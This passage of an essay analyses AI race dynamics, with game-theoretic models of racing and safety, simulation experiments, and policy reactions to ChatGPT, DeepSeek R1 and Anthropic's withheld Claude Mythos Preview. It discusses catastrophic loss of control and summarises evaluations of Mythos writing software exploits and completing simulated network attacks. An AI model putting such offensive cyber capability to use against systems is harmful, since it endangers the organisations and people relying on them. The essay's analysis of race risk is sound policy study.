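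Congress did not provide money on that scale. Civilian agencies spent about $1.8 billion on AI research in fiscal year 2023, when the commission had recommended $4 billion. The Pentagon's budget requests for AI stayed roughly flat in the first years after China's plan, at $927 million for fiscal year 2020, $841 million for 2021 and $874 million for 2022. They did not reach $1.8 billion until 2024, after the release of ChatGPT had created another reason to spend. The commission had more success with export controls. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China. By then, several people who had worked for the commission were in the government.

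The Chinese plan was also useful to people who wanted less government regulation. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, testified to the Senate about the misuse of his users' data. He warned that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors.

The State Council's plan called for building a "first-mover advantage" in AI, in a passage about innovation and national strength. Most of the plan covered uses of AI in areas such as hospitals, factories and transport. Some American readers read much more into it. An article published by NDU Press (2021), at the Pentagon's National Defense University, connected the phrase "first-mover advantage" with a scenario from the AI safety literature in which a country's early lead in AI reinforces itself until nobody can catch up.

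In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", a crash programme to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to do most intellectual work. He said OpenAI needed billions of dollars of government money to keep up. The *New Yorker* reported the episode, and Transformer retells it. One official later concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch".

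That is one unnamed official's judgement, looking back, but the public record of the time supports it. In 2016 Pan, who would soon lead the Chinese plan's advisers, considered whether machines would surpass people in general intelligence and wrote that this was "unlikely to occur in the next 60 years".

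## Whether seeing a rival's progress makes competitors less careful

American officials cited China's 2017 plan much as they had cited Sputnik and Japan's Fifth Generation project, as proof that a rival was moving fast. Many people fear that competitors who see a rival's progress will cut corners to keep up. Historians cannot settle whether they do, because they cannot compare the 1950s with a version in which Sputnik never launched. Researchers have therefore built mathematical models of races, in which they can change what the competitors know and keep everything else the same. A few have also observed people playing simplified races.

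### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model. It was first published as a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, then in a journal in 2016. The model was designed for artificial intelligence but fits any race with a large prize for coming first.

Each team's capability is equally likely to be any number between 0 and m. The team then chooses a level of care, s, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Care slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its care, and the highest score wins. The winner's technology works safely with probability s and causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − s. For example, a team with capability 0.7 and care 0.4 scores 0.3, which beats a more capable team with capability 0.9 and care 0.7, which scores 0.2. The winning team then has a 60 percent chance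 of causing a disaster.

The number m measures how much skill matters compared with haste. Dropping all care can raise a score by at most 1, which is a small advantage if capabilities range up to 10 but a decisive one if they range only up to 0.1.

A team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe win at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. The team doesn't mind who wins safely if e is 0, but considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster if e is 1. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices that neither team wants to change given what the other is doing.

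Suppose that neither team knows any capability, including its own. Both choose the same level of care, s, and each wins half the time. If one team reduces its care by a tiny ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/m. Winning rather than losing is worth s − s(1 − e), or se, so the expected gain is εse/m. But in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway, the chance of disaster rises by ε, so the expected loss is ε/2. The gain equals the loss when s = m/(2e). Care cannot exceed 1, so if m/(2e) is greater than 1, both teams choose complete care.

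Now suppose that both capabilities are public and one team leads by d. The laggard can win only by taking at least d less care than the leader. If the leader's care is s, overtaking is worth about s − d to the laggard and losing is worth s(1 − e), so overtaking is worthwhile only if s is greater than d/e. The leader therefore takes the most care it can without making overtaking worthwhile, which is s = d/e, again up to a maximum of 1.

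With m and e both equal to 1, teams that know nothing choose a care level of s = 1/2, and the risk of disaster is 1/2. When everything is public, the leader's care equals its lead. Two numbers picked at random between 0 and 1 differ by 1/3 on average, so average care is 1/3 and the average risk is 2/3. Both results match Armstrong and colleagues' formulas for any number of teams.

### What each team knows about itself

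With m and e equal to 1, the average risk rises from 1/2 to 2/3 when teams learn their own capabilities, and learning a rival's as well does not change it. In the first case, the teams knew neither. If each team knows only its own capability, x, it chooses s = x/(1 + e), and the more capable team always wins. The winner's capability averages 2/3, so its care averages 1/3 and the risk is 2/3.

The table gives the risk of disaster, calculated from the paper's formulas.

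| Race | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, m = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, m = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, m = 1, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Three teams, m = 1, e = 1 | 67% | 75% | 75% |

A government usually knows more about its own programme than about its rival's, so the last two columns most closely match the situation before and after a demonstration. Revealing capabilities makes the race more dangerous in the second row, where enmity is total and skill matters more, but safer in the third row, where the teams are less hostile. The claim in the paper's abstract that danger grows with everything the teams learn about each other is stronger than its formulas support.

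The first column still matters in a new field because, as Armstrong and colleagues point out, AI researchers know what resources they have but not how hard the problem is, so they effectively don't know their own capability. A team can learn about its own prospects, as well as its rival's, from a demonstration that something is possible.

The risk also varies widely around these averages. With m and e equal to 1, the risk is 90 percent when the public lead is 0.1, but only 20 percent when it is 0.8. Publicity makes the race safer than complete ignorance whenever the lead is larger than 1/2, which happens a quarter of the time.

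### Enmity and new competitors

A demonstration can also make rivals more hostile and draw in new competitors. Two mildly hostile teams (enmity e = 0.5, m = 1) that know nothing about anyone's capability take complete care, so there is no risk. If a demonstration makes every team's capability public, the risk rises to 42 percent. It rises to 67 percent if the demonstration also raises enmity to 1, and to 75 percent if a third equally hostile team then joins.

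How much risk each change adds depends on the order in which the changes happen. If enmity had risen first, the risk would have gone from zero to 50 percent, then to 67 percent when the third team joined and to 75 percent when the capabilities became public. Making the capabilities public would then have added 8 points instead of 42.

The events of 1957, 1981 and 2016 all led to new government programmes, but not every new programme competes for the same goal. Britain's Alvey programme, for example, was not mainly an attempt to build a reasoning computer before Japan did. Extra teams can even reduce the risk when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. If m is 10 and e is 1, the formulas give a risk of 1.3 percent with two teams and 0.5 percent with five. The risk falls because only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to beat four others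 than one.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety in a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI). When the same total resources are spread over more firms, the industry puts more into speed, and AGI is more likely to be disastrous when it arrives. Once the number of firms passes a critical level, they keep racing even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good. They do so because a disaster would hit a firm whether or not it had raced, and racing gives it a chance to win.

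In the model, a firm also has a reason to let rivals see what it is doing. If it can convincingly commit to working more slowly and safely, its competitors should slow down too, according to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work. Seeing that a rival is careful can therefore have the opposite effect to seeing that it is fast. Sputnik and AlphaGo gave observers plenty of evidence about performance but almost none about how carefully anyone had worked.

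### When information makes a race safer

In the 2013 model, the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) add luck in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. In their model of a race between two states, a number called decisiveness determines how much a higher score improves a state's chance of winning. A state whose score is 0.2 higher wins 55 percent of the time if decisiveness is 1, 77 percent if it is 6 and 98 percent if it is 20.

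They found that publishing both states' capabilities has two opposite effects. States that discover a wide gap compete less, while states that discover a narrow one cut corners. When luck matters a lot, the first effect is larger, so public knowledge is safer than each state knowing only its own capability. When small leads are nearly certain to win, public knowledge can be more dangerous. In their main simulation, with high enmity, public knowledge became the more dangerous condition at a decisiveness of about 6.

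Decisiveness may rise during a single race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the American and British governments were much more confident that a bomb was possible. On this account, openness becomes more dangerous as a field develops.

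Emery-Xu and colleagues also apply the model to history. They classify the space race after Sputnik as risky because the narrow gap was public. They say secrecy made the United States believe it was far behind in the missile race, and suggest that the Soviet Union might have prevented the American build-up by proving what it really had. The missile gap gives this idea only limited support, because the build-up continued after satellite photographs had corrected the estimates. Sputnik is also hard to place in the model, because it made the power of one Soviet rocket public but left the number of missiles secret, and so contributed to both cases.

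A hostile state that is behind in a race can be more dangerous than one that is level. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that gain knowledge over time and can always see how much the other has. In each period, they decide whether to deploy a technology now or wait until they understand it better. A disaster hurts both and is worse than losing. If enmity is high, a state that is behind but still has a reasonable chance of winning may gamble on a version it barely understands. Catching up lets it get the same performance more safely, so the total risk falls. If enmity is moderate or the lagging state has little chance of winning, it waits, and catching up makes the race riskier.

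The model assumes that each state always knows the other's position, so it covers openness about technical knowledge, not about who is ahead. Stafford and colleagues reason that openness lowers the risk when it brings two hostile and capable states level, but can raise it sharply when it turns a state with no chance into a serious competitor. A rival can learn from a satellite in orbit how far ahead its builders are, but not how to build the rocket, so a demonstration may leave a laggard frustrated without helping it catch up. *The IAEA Solution* (2022) examines a possible remedy, in which the leader shares other discoveries if the laggard agrees not to pursue the dangerous technology. When the prize is large, the bargain works only for some sizes of gap between the two states.

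Safety research can also backfire in this model. In one example with low enmity, the two states always deploy their most powerful version if its chance of causing a disaster is below about 17 percent. Above about 20 percent, they can settle on waiting while one is behind and using a weaker, safer version if they draw level. Cutting the risk from 21 to 16 percent would therefore increase the overall danger, because both states would start using the powerful version. Further cuts below 17 percent reduce the danger. At high enmity, safety research is more likely to help, since the states are already willing to use risky versions.

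### When it pays to stop

The models so far assume that the race goes ahead. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask when two countries would choose to pause work on superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly everything). In their model, each country either pauses, which removes the risk of catastrophe, or races, which carries a 15 percent risk if it wins. Unlike the 2013 model, theirs allows the harm from a catastrophe to exceed the value of winning.

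Their formulas give two thresholds for two equally capable countries in a winner-takes-all race, with little doubt about how capability turns into victory. If a catastrophe would be more than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, neither country gains by breaking a mutual pause. But a country whose rival is already racing gains by pausing only if the catastrophe would be more than about 8.9 times as bad. Between these thresholds, both a mutual pause and a mutual race are stable, so the outcome depends on what each country expects the other to do.

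A demonstration that convinced both countries that superintelligence was achievable would reduce the uncertainty about who would win. Halving that uncertainty raises the first threshold from about 0.8 to 1.6, which makes a pause harder to keep. If the demonstration showed that one country was well ahead, the leader would become more willing to pause and the laggard less willing. With a lead of 0.2, the laggard keeps to a mutual pause only if a catastrophe would be at least about 3.6 times as bad as winning would be good. A demonstration that frightened both governments about losing control would make a pause easier to keep, because they would see losing control as a worse outcome.

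In this model, both countries know the size of the gap between them. Roussel and colleagues conjecture that uncertainty about the gap would make a pause easier to sustain, but they have not derived this. They also leave out how either country would check that the other had stopped. Two of them work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. This doesn't undermine the algebra, but it is a reason to look closely at their suggestion that governments may soon be worried enough to pause. They support that suggestion with opinion polls, declarations and new safety institutes, none of which required a country to give up a lead.

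### What people do in simulated races

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) describes an online experiment in which pairs of people played rival companies. The researchers recruited 471 participants and analysed the choices of 338, in 172 pairs. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved the company forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved it one and a half steps and usually earned more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 percent chance of ending after each round from then on. The winner received 100 units, worth £2, or half that in a tie. But a winner could lose everything, and the risk rose with the share of unsafe choices, up to 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

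| Maximum risk | Share of unsafe choices | Average earnings if both are always safe | Average earnings if both are always unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64% | 59 units | 61 units |
| 60% | 56% | 59 units | 27 units |
| 90% | 56% | 59 units | 7 units |

The earnings are calculated from the rules, assuming a race of average length. At a maximum risk of 10 percent, two reckless players earned slightly more than two careful ones, so choosing unsafe there was not much of a failure. At 90 percent, two reckless players did ruinously badly, yet people still chose unsafe more than half the time. Before collecting the data, the researchers predicted that players would be more careful at 90 percent than at 60, and that people's general taste for risk would affect their choices. The results supported neither prediction.

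The rival's previous choice was the best predictor of whether a player would choose the unsafe option. In one of the statistical models, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high after the rival had made one. A player who would otherwise have chosen the unsafe option half the time would then choose it about 70 percent of the time.

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. Players who were behind made more unsafe choices mainly when both players had just chosen safe. Among players who had just chosen unsafe, those who were ahead made slightly more unsafe choices. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their main predictions had failed, and they caution that the patterns may not be causal. They also added the 10 percent group later, and about two thirds of it came from South Africa, compared with under a quarter of the 60 percent group.

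Every player could see the rival's choices, progress and accumulated risk after each round. The experiment is therefore evidence that people copy a rival's visible recklessness, but without a second group of players who could not see their rivals, it cannot show whether seeing that recklessness made people less careful. Also, a disaster in the experiment could hurt only a winner, whereas in the mathematical models it hurts everyone.

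Simulation games are richer but harder to interpret. In Intelligence Rising, people play the American and Chinese governments and companies such as Microsoft and Baidu as AI advances. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) collects the impressions that the game's three lead facilitators formed over 43 games, almost 200 hours of play, between September 2020 and July 2024. Companies usually ended up racing each other, and players often stressed safety to governments while giving it low priority inside their firms. Spying and theft of AI models were widespread. The losing side often used military force to stop the other from deploying its most powerful system, much like the frustrated laggard in the model by Stafford and colleagues.

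In these games, governments usually had to impose agreements to slow down, and deception was common even then. Gruetzemacher told Axios, for *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), that the race was very sensitive to changes of power in the United States. But the game starts from conditions resembling a race, so it cannot show how often such races begin. It is also meant partly to make players aware of catastrophic risk. The facilitators were describing patterns from memory and did not compare groups of players who had different information.

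### Whether talk of a race can start one

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University distinguished the dangers of a race from the dangers of talking about one. They argued that the language of a race can do harm even if nobody is racing, because it encourages fear and haste, makes slow consultation about the uses of AI seem dispensable, and may lead others to start competing. In terms of the 2013 model, a speech can increase enmity and the number of teams without changing anyone's technology.

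Experiments on simpler games suggest that words alone can have this effect. Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross reported in *The Name of the Game* (2004) that about two thirds of players cooperated when the experimenters called a game the Community Game, but about a third did when they called it the Wall Street Game, even though the payoffs were identical. Tore Ellingsen and colleagues (2012) found a similar effect when both players moved at once, but it disappeared when one moved first and the other could see the move. The name seems to have changed what players expected of each other, which matters less when they can see what the other does.

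This result also supports the opposing argument that people must name a race if it is real. A government that refuses to acknowledge a rival's programme may fail to prepare for it, and cannot easily negotiate limits on it. According to Roussel and colleagues, the American Enterprise Institute argued similarly against a pause. The institute cited Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, who had announced a path to superintelligence and more than $53 billion of investment, and concluded that stopping alone would help China.

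But racing is not necessarily the best response to a real rival. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* (2026), an essay by a philosophy teacher, disputes the game theory behind the popular argument that "if we don't build it, then they will." In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. But if the potential catastrophe is bad enough, each side would prefer to stop if the other did too, and the main obstacle is then mistrust. People who agree that China is investing heavily can therefore still disagree about whether it would slow down if the United States did.

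Calling something a race may also change how much danger officials will accept. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that they might tolerate a greater than 10 percent risk of losing control of AI if falling behind seemed unacceptable. The secret panel that advised Eisenhower in 1957 reasoned similarly. The 2026 paper also expects a race to increase secrecy, which would make it harder for the public to check whether the rival is as close as officials claim. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's warning therefore applies most strongly when people announce a race without good evidence of the rival's position, as American politicians did during the missile gap and as critics accused AI companies of doing in 2025.

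### What the models leave out

Most of these models treat each competitor's capability or resources as fixed. Emery-Xu and colleagues justify this by arguing that technology races are too short for military budgets to grow much. But research spending by NASA and its predecessor more than tripled in the first full budget year after Sputnik. The money that follows such a shock can pay for more testing as well as faster work, as NASA's engine tests for Apollo suggest.

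In these models, more care also always means slower progress. In practice, a competitor gains nothing from a rocket that explodes, and care can save time, as it did on Minuteman. The trade-off fits safety better than reliability, because an engineer who leaves out protection against an unauthorised launch may win the race, while leaving out a test of whether the engine will start may lose it.

The models also treat each government as a single player, but the air force, Congress and missile manufacturers all gained from larger programmes, whatever the risk to the country. Players in the models never misread what they see, whereas the analysts behind the missile gap misread the evidence about Soviet missiles.

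In the models that end with a single disaster, nobody can learn from it. Most real accidents are smaller and leave people able to change course, as NASA did after the early failures of its Ranger moon probes. Competitors can also learn from each other's accidents if they hear about them. If two programmes conceal their accidents, as the Soviet Union did in 1960, each may have to discover the same fault for itself. But a humiliating public failure like Vanguard's also gives politicians another reason to demand a quick success.

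## ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Claude Mythos, 2022 to 2026

Three AI systems alarmed governments between 2022 and 2026. OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model nearly as good as the best American ones. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but kept it from the public because it was unusually good at breaking into computers. Anthropic itself warned that Mythos was dangerous, whereas Sputnik and AlphaGo had alarmed people by succeeding at something difficult.

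### ChatGPT and the money for safety

ChatGPT contained little new science. OpenAI had finished training the model behind it early in 2022 and was already selling programmers access to similar ones. The new part was a free web page where anyone could type a question. By one widely quoted estimate, ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users within about two months of its release.

The Biden administration issued its controls on selling advanced chips to China on 7 October 2022, almost eight weeks before ChatGPT was released, so they cannot have been a response to it. But ChatGPT gave officials a new reason to keep the controls. According to Transformer, senior members of the administration became more worried about artificial general intelligence after the release. Many in Washington came to believe that it would arrive soon and give a lasting advantage to whichever country had it first.

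In Britain the shock led to spending on safety. In March 2023 the government promised about £900 million for a supercomputer and other machines for AI research, and in April it gave £100 million to a new Foundation Model Taskforce. ChatGPT had little influence on the computer spending, which followed from an official review begun in June 2022, before ChatGPT's release. It probably had much more influence on the taskforce, since Britain's 2021 AI strategy had mentioned the long-term dangers of AI but had not proposed a body to test models.

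At first ministers wanted the taskforce to help Britain develop and use its own models as well as make them safe. Its purpose narrowed to safety over the next few months, as prominent scientists gave public warnings. ChatGPT had made AI urgent, but people worried about its risks turned the money towards safety. Geoffrey Hinton, one of AlexNet's creators, left Google in May to speak freely about those risks. In June the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, appointed Ian Hogarth to run the taskforce. Hogarth, an investor, had recently called in the *Financial Times* for companies to slow their race towards "God-like AI".

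Sunak also held the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause serious harm. The taskforce then became the AI Safety Institute.

| Measure | Date | Sum | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| British taskforce | April 2023 | £100 million | Start-up funding for what became the AI Safety Institute |
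| British AI Research Resource | November 2023 | £300 million, up from £100 million | Computers for AI research, with priority for the institute |
| British safety grants | May 2024 | £8.5 million | Research on protecting society from AI's risks |
| American AI Safety Institute | March 2024 | Up to $10 million | Tests and standards for one year |

The £100 million was only a ninth of what the government had promised for computers two months after ChatGPT became famous. But spending on computers was already rising, while the safety work started from almost nothing. The American institute had much less money. President Biden had signed a long executive order on AI two days before the summit, but Congress cut the budget of the institute's parent agency in the same law that provided the $10 million.

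The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT was released. Members of the European Parliament later used the alarm over ChatGPT to add duties for makers of general-purpose models. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy argued that these companies should mostly regulate themselves, partly because France and Germany had promising start-ups.

China's rules on generative AI are a poor example of a shock raising safety spending, because they came with no known safety budget. The government drafted strict rules in April 2023 and softened them by July. Singer and Sheehan link the change to the economy as well as ChatGPT. Growth had fallen to 3.1 percent in 2022, and youth unemployment reached 21.3 percent in June 2023. The legal scholar Zhang Linghan titled an article on the rules "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security", a phrase common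 in party circles.

Companies bore the burden of complying with the final rules, which required them to register their services with the government. They registered 64 in 2023 and 238 in 2024. Inspectors concentrated on how the models answered politically sensitive questions, so the figures are weak evidence of protection against accidents. When Chinese and American officials met in Geneva in May 2024, the Americans brought technical specialists to discuss safety. The Chinese delegation included more diplomats, who had other priorities, and the talks stalled.

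ChatGPT's success made leading American companies more secretive. In March 2023 OpenAI published a technical report on its next model, GPT-4, that gave no details of the model's size, its training data or how the company had built it. OpenAI cited both competition and safety. Outsiders could not tell which mattered more, since either would be a reason to withhold the same details.

### China as an argument for opposite policies

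American technology companies had been warning about Chinese AI since 2017, and they did so more often after ChatGPT's release. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote that the greatest risk of AI was that China would use it to dominate the world. In 2024 his firm paid for a website opposing SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests of the most powerful models. According to the site, the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The governor vetoed the bill that September, mainly for other reasons.

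On 21 January 2025, the day after President Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang of the data company Scale AI took out a full-page newspaper advertisement with the message "America Must Win the AI War". Few Americans had heard of DeepSeek's R1 model at the time. When the new administration asked for advice on its AI policy, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its reply. It used the rivalry to argue for faster construction of data centres, more government use of AI and looser copyright rules.

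Companies also used China to argue for opposite policies. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wanted tighter controls on chips so that China could not build powerful AI first. Nvidia, which sells the chips, called the controls misguided and argued that America would win by sharing its technology with the world. If competition with China can be used to justify both policies, China's progress does not explain why a government chose one of them. Transformer, which collected these examples, gets most of its funding from a foundation that also funds work on catastrophic AI risks, so it has a position in the dispute. But the advertisement and the official submissions are public.

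### What R1 revealed

DeepSeek let anyone download R1 and published an account of how it had trained the model. Much of the alarm was about the apparent cost. The company had reported that the final training of V3, the model from which it made R1, took 2.788 million Nvidia H800 chip-hours, or about $5.6 million at $2 per chip-hour. That figure left out what the company had paid for the chips and, as DeepSeek pointed out, its earlier research and experiments.

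That figure had been public since December 2024, but investors reacted to it only a month later. On 27 January 2025, after DeepSeek's app had reached the top of Apple's American download chart, Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent. The company lost nearly $600 billion in value, then the largest one-day loss in American stock market history. By July it was worth more than $4 trillion, well above its value before the fall. Soviet scientists had also announced Sputnik's launch in advance, and in both cases much of the surprise came from not having followed what the rival had said.

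Andreessen had called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment" the day before the fall. Like Sputnik, R1 showed that a rival was closer than many Americans believed. But the Soviet Union had kept its rocket secret, while DeepSeek gave away its model. R1 is also weak evidence about whether the chip controls worked, because Nvidia had designed the H800 to comply with the October 2022 rules, and the United States did not ban its sale to China until a year later. Singer and Sheehan add that Chinese companies had stockpiled chips before the controls could hurt them, and that a later shortage may have delayed DeepSeek's next model.

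### American policies that were already under way

American officials cited competition with China as a reason for three large policy changes in 2025. All three had at least partly begun before the market fall of 27 January.

| Measure | Date | Earlier step | Provision for safety or reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of Biden's AI order | 20 January 2025 | Republican election platform, July 2024 | Ended a duty to report safety tests |
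| AI Action Plan | 23 July 2025 | Trump ordered it on 23 January | Recommended research and testing, without sums |
| Genesis Mission | 24 November 2025 | Energy Department proposal, 2024 | Rules for protecting data and computers, no separate research budget |

Trump revoked Biden's order on the day DeepSeek released R1, so the model cannot have been the reason. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* dates the change to his fourth day in office, when he signed a second order telling agencies to undo what they had done under Biden's. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, still used R1 to defend the decision, saying that it proved the race was very competitive and that Biden's order had "hamstrung American AI companies". This is an unusually clear example of officials using an event to justify something they had already done.

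The second January order, issued three days after R1's release but four days before Nvidia's shares fell, also gave officials 180 days to write the AI Action Plan. R1 may still have affected the plan. Its measures included encouraging American companies to release models that anyone could download, as DeepSeek had done, and having the government test Chinese models for agreement with the Communist Party's views. The plan's opening line describes a race for "global dominance in AI", and its introduction refers to the space race.

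The plan also addressed safety, recommending research into how models work internally, how to control them and how to make them robust, as well as government tests of their risks to national security. But these recommendations came without funding amounts or a later budget, so they are weak evidence that officials gave safety much weight.

The Genesis Mission had the longest history of the three. Trump instructed the Energy Department to combine the data and supercomputers of its national laboratories to train AI for science, and to demonstrate a first working version within 270 days. He compared the effort to the Manhattan Project. The laboratories had wanted such a programme for years, and in 2024, under Biden, the department had proposed a similar one. Two senators had introduced a bill to spend $2.4 billion a year on it for five years. Congress did not pass the bill, but in July 2025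 it provided $150 million for related work. The order that launched the mission contained no new money, because only Congress can appropriate it. Like many of the scientists who gained from Sputnik, the laboratories already had a proposal, and talk of a race helped them present it to a new president.

### DeepSeek's staff and the Chinese view of the race

R1 gave Chinese leaders more confidence in their own industry, and local governments and state-owned companies hurried to use DeepSeek's models. Venture capital for Chinese AI start-ups, however, fell by nearly half in the first quarter of 2025 from a year earlier.

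DeepSeek's models stayed open, but its staff faced more restrictions. Singer and Sheehan describe reports that provincial officials screened investors before they could meet the company's leaders and told recruiters to stop approaching its staff. Some employees reportedly handed over their passports because they had access to information that the government might treat as a state secret. Officials also told leading AI researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. Foreign engineers could still study DeepSeek's published methods but had fewer chances to talk to the people who invented them.

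Chinese companies and officials paid somewhat more attention to safety in the same period. Around the time of R1's release, sixteen companies made safety commitments similar to those foreign companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit. Xi Jinping warned the party's leadership that AI could bring unprecedented risks. Nobody has published evidence that R1 caused either step, and the companies must have prepared their commitments before its release.

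Some Chinese specialists objected to the language of a new space race because it made their work harder. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the American think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the Action Plan came out. A Chinese participant told her group that the plan's first line made it very difficult for people in China to argue for safeguards. The objection supports Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's warning that talk of a race can help start one.

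Chinese policy also gives some reason to doubt that both countries were racing for the same thing. The government's AI+ initiative concentrates on using AI throughout the economy and does not mention artificial general intelligence. The five-year plan of March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" towards it. But the heads of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu AI have all said they want to build it. Chinese companies may have lacked the money to do so. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion by 2026, whereas Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

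Britain and the United States renamed their AI safety bodies in 2025. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February, and its American counterpart became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June. JD Vance, the American vice-president, told a Paris summit in February that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". These changes came soon after DeepSeek released R1, but Trump had campaigned against Biden's AI policy before the model's release.

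### Whether rivalry justifies lighter rules

People who want lighter rules argue that safeguards in one country do little good if another country builds the same technology without them. Sacks made a version of this argument in May 2026, when he said Chinese and other models would have advanced hacking abilities within six months. He thought the government should strengthen American computer systems and leave American companies alone. If he was right about the timing, restraining one company would delay the danger only briefly.

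His claim about Biden's order is harder to defend. The order's main requirement, that companies report safety tests to the government, applied to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, and no known model had passed that level when Biden signed it. It did not require companies to get permission before releasing a model. R1 is also a weak example for his side, because DeepSeek developed it in a country that made companies register their chatbots and test the chatbots' answers. But China's rules mostly concerned political content, so they do not show how a strict safety test would have affected DeepSeek.

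Some rules set a company back more than others. If a rival is six months behind, a rule that makes the company wait 90 days before releasing a model uses up half of that lead, while a 30-day wait uses up a sixth. But the company can keep developing its next model while it waits, so it loses sales and experience with users, and perhaps little research time. The argument for lighter rules is therefore stronger against limits on training than against a short test before release.

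In *AI Governance by Phone Call*, the law professors Kevin Frazier and Alan Rozenshtein (2026) accept that a 90-day review has real drawbacks. They quote Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who objected that companies had recently released six models in three months, a pace that could overwhelm the testers. But they conclude that the review is worthwhile because, without settled rules, officials will still intervene, either privately or in a panic after an attack. Events in the summer of 2026 gave this argument considerable support.

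### Mythos and the size of the jump

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, mainly large technology companies, so that they could fix their software before attackers had similar tools. The programme, Project Glasswing, offered up to $100 million worth of free use. That is not far below the £100 million with which Britain started its taskforce, though the service cost Anthropic less to provide than it normally charged.

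The model's abilities followed earlier advances. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from IAPS, a think tank that called for urgent action, notes that models were already sophisticated hackers in 2025 and that Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had made a notable jump in February 2026. The British AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* similarly describes a step up at a time when such abilities were already improving quickly.

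An attacker must find a flaw in a program and then write an exploit, code that takes advantage of the flaw. The most careful public review, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), treats these skills separately. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, most of which measured exploit writing, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent range of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with a range of one to five.

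Some sceptics had thought Mythos and GPT-5.5 were equally good. Epoch AI attributes this partly to early tests of an unfinished version of Mythos, which was close to GPT-5.5. Other tests were too easy to show a difference, and both models scored near the maximum. On one of the British institute's harder simulated networks, the finished Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, which no other model had done even once.

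The evidence about finding flaws is less clear. At 21 large organisations, public disclosures of serious flaws were about 2.4 times their 2025 average in April and 3.6 times in May. But those organisations were also spending far more on looking for flaws, and older models might have found many of the same ones if someone had paid to run them. Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, heavily checked free software whose maintainers had already used other AI tools on it. Mythos's advantage may have been that it raised fewer false alarms overall and was better at identifying which flaws were serious.

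If Mythos was seven months ahead of the trend, other models could be expected to match its ability to write exploits by about November 2026. Anthropic's announcement gave governments some months to prepare for a real danger.

### Bankers, regulators and a cancelled ceremony

On the day of the announcement, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called the heads of large banks to a meeting about the risk. Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) describes the meeting as urgent. It was easy to arrange because many of the bankers were already in Washington for another meeting. Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) reports that Kevin Hassett, Trump's economic adviser, confirmed the meeting on television.

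Canada's banking regulator also reacted in April, by emailing the technology chiefs of Canadian banks. The email named Mythos and became public only through an access-to-information request, according to *Canada’s banking regulator named Claude Mythos in a warning to banks* (Stanciuc, 2026). Because the regulator had not published the email, it is better evidence than a speech that officials were thinking about Mythos.

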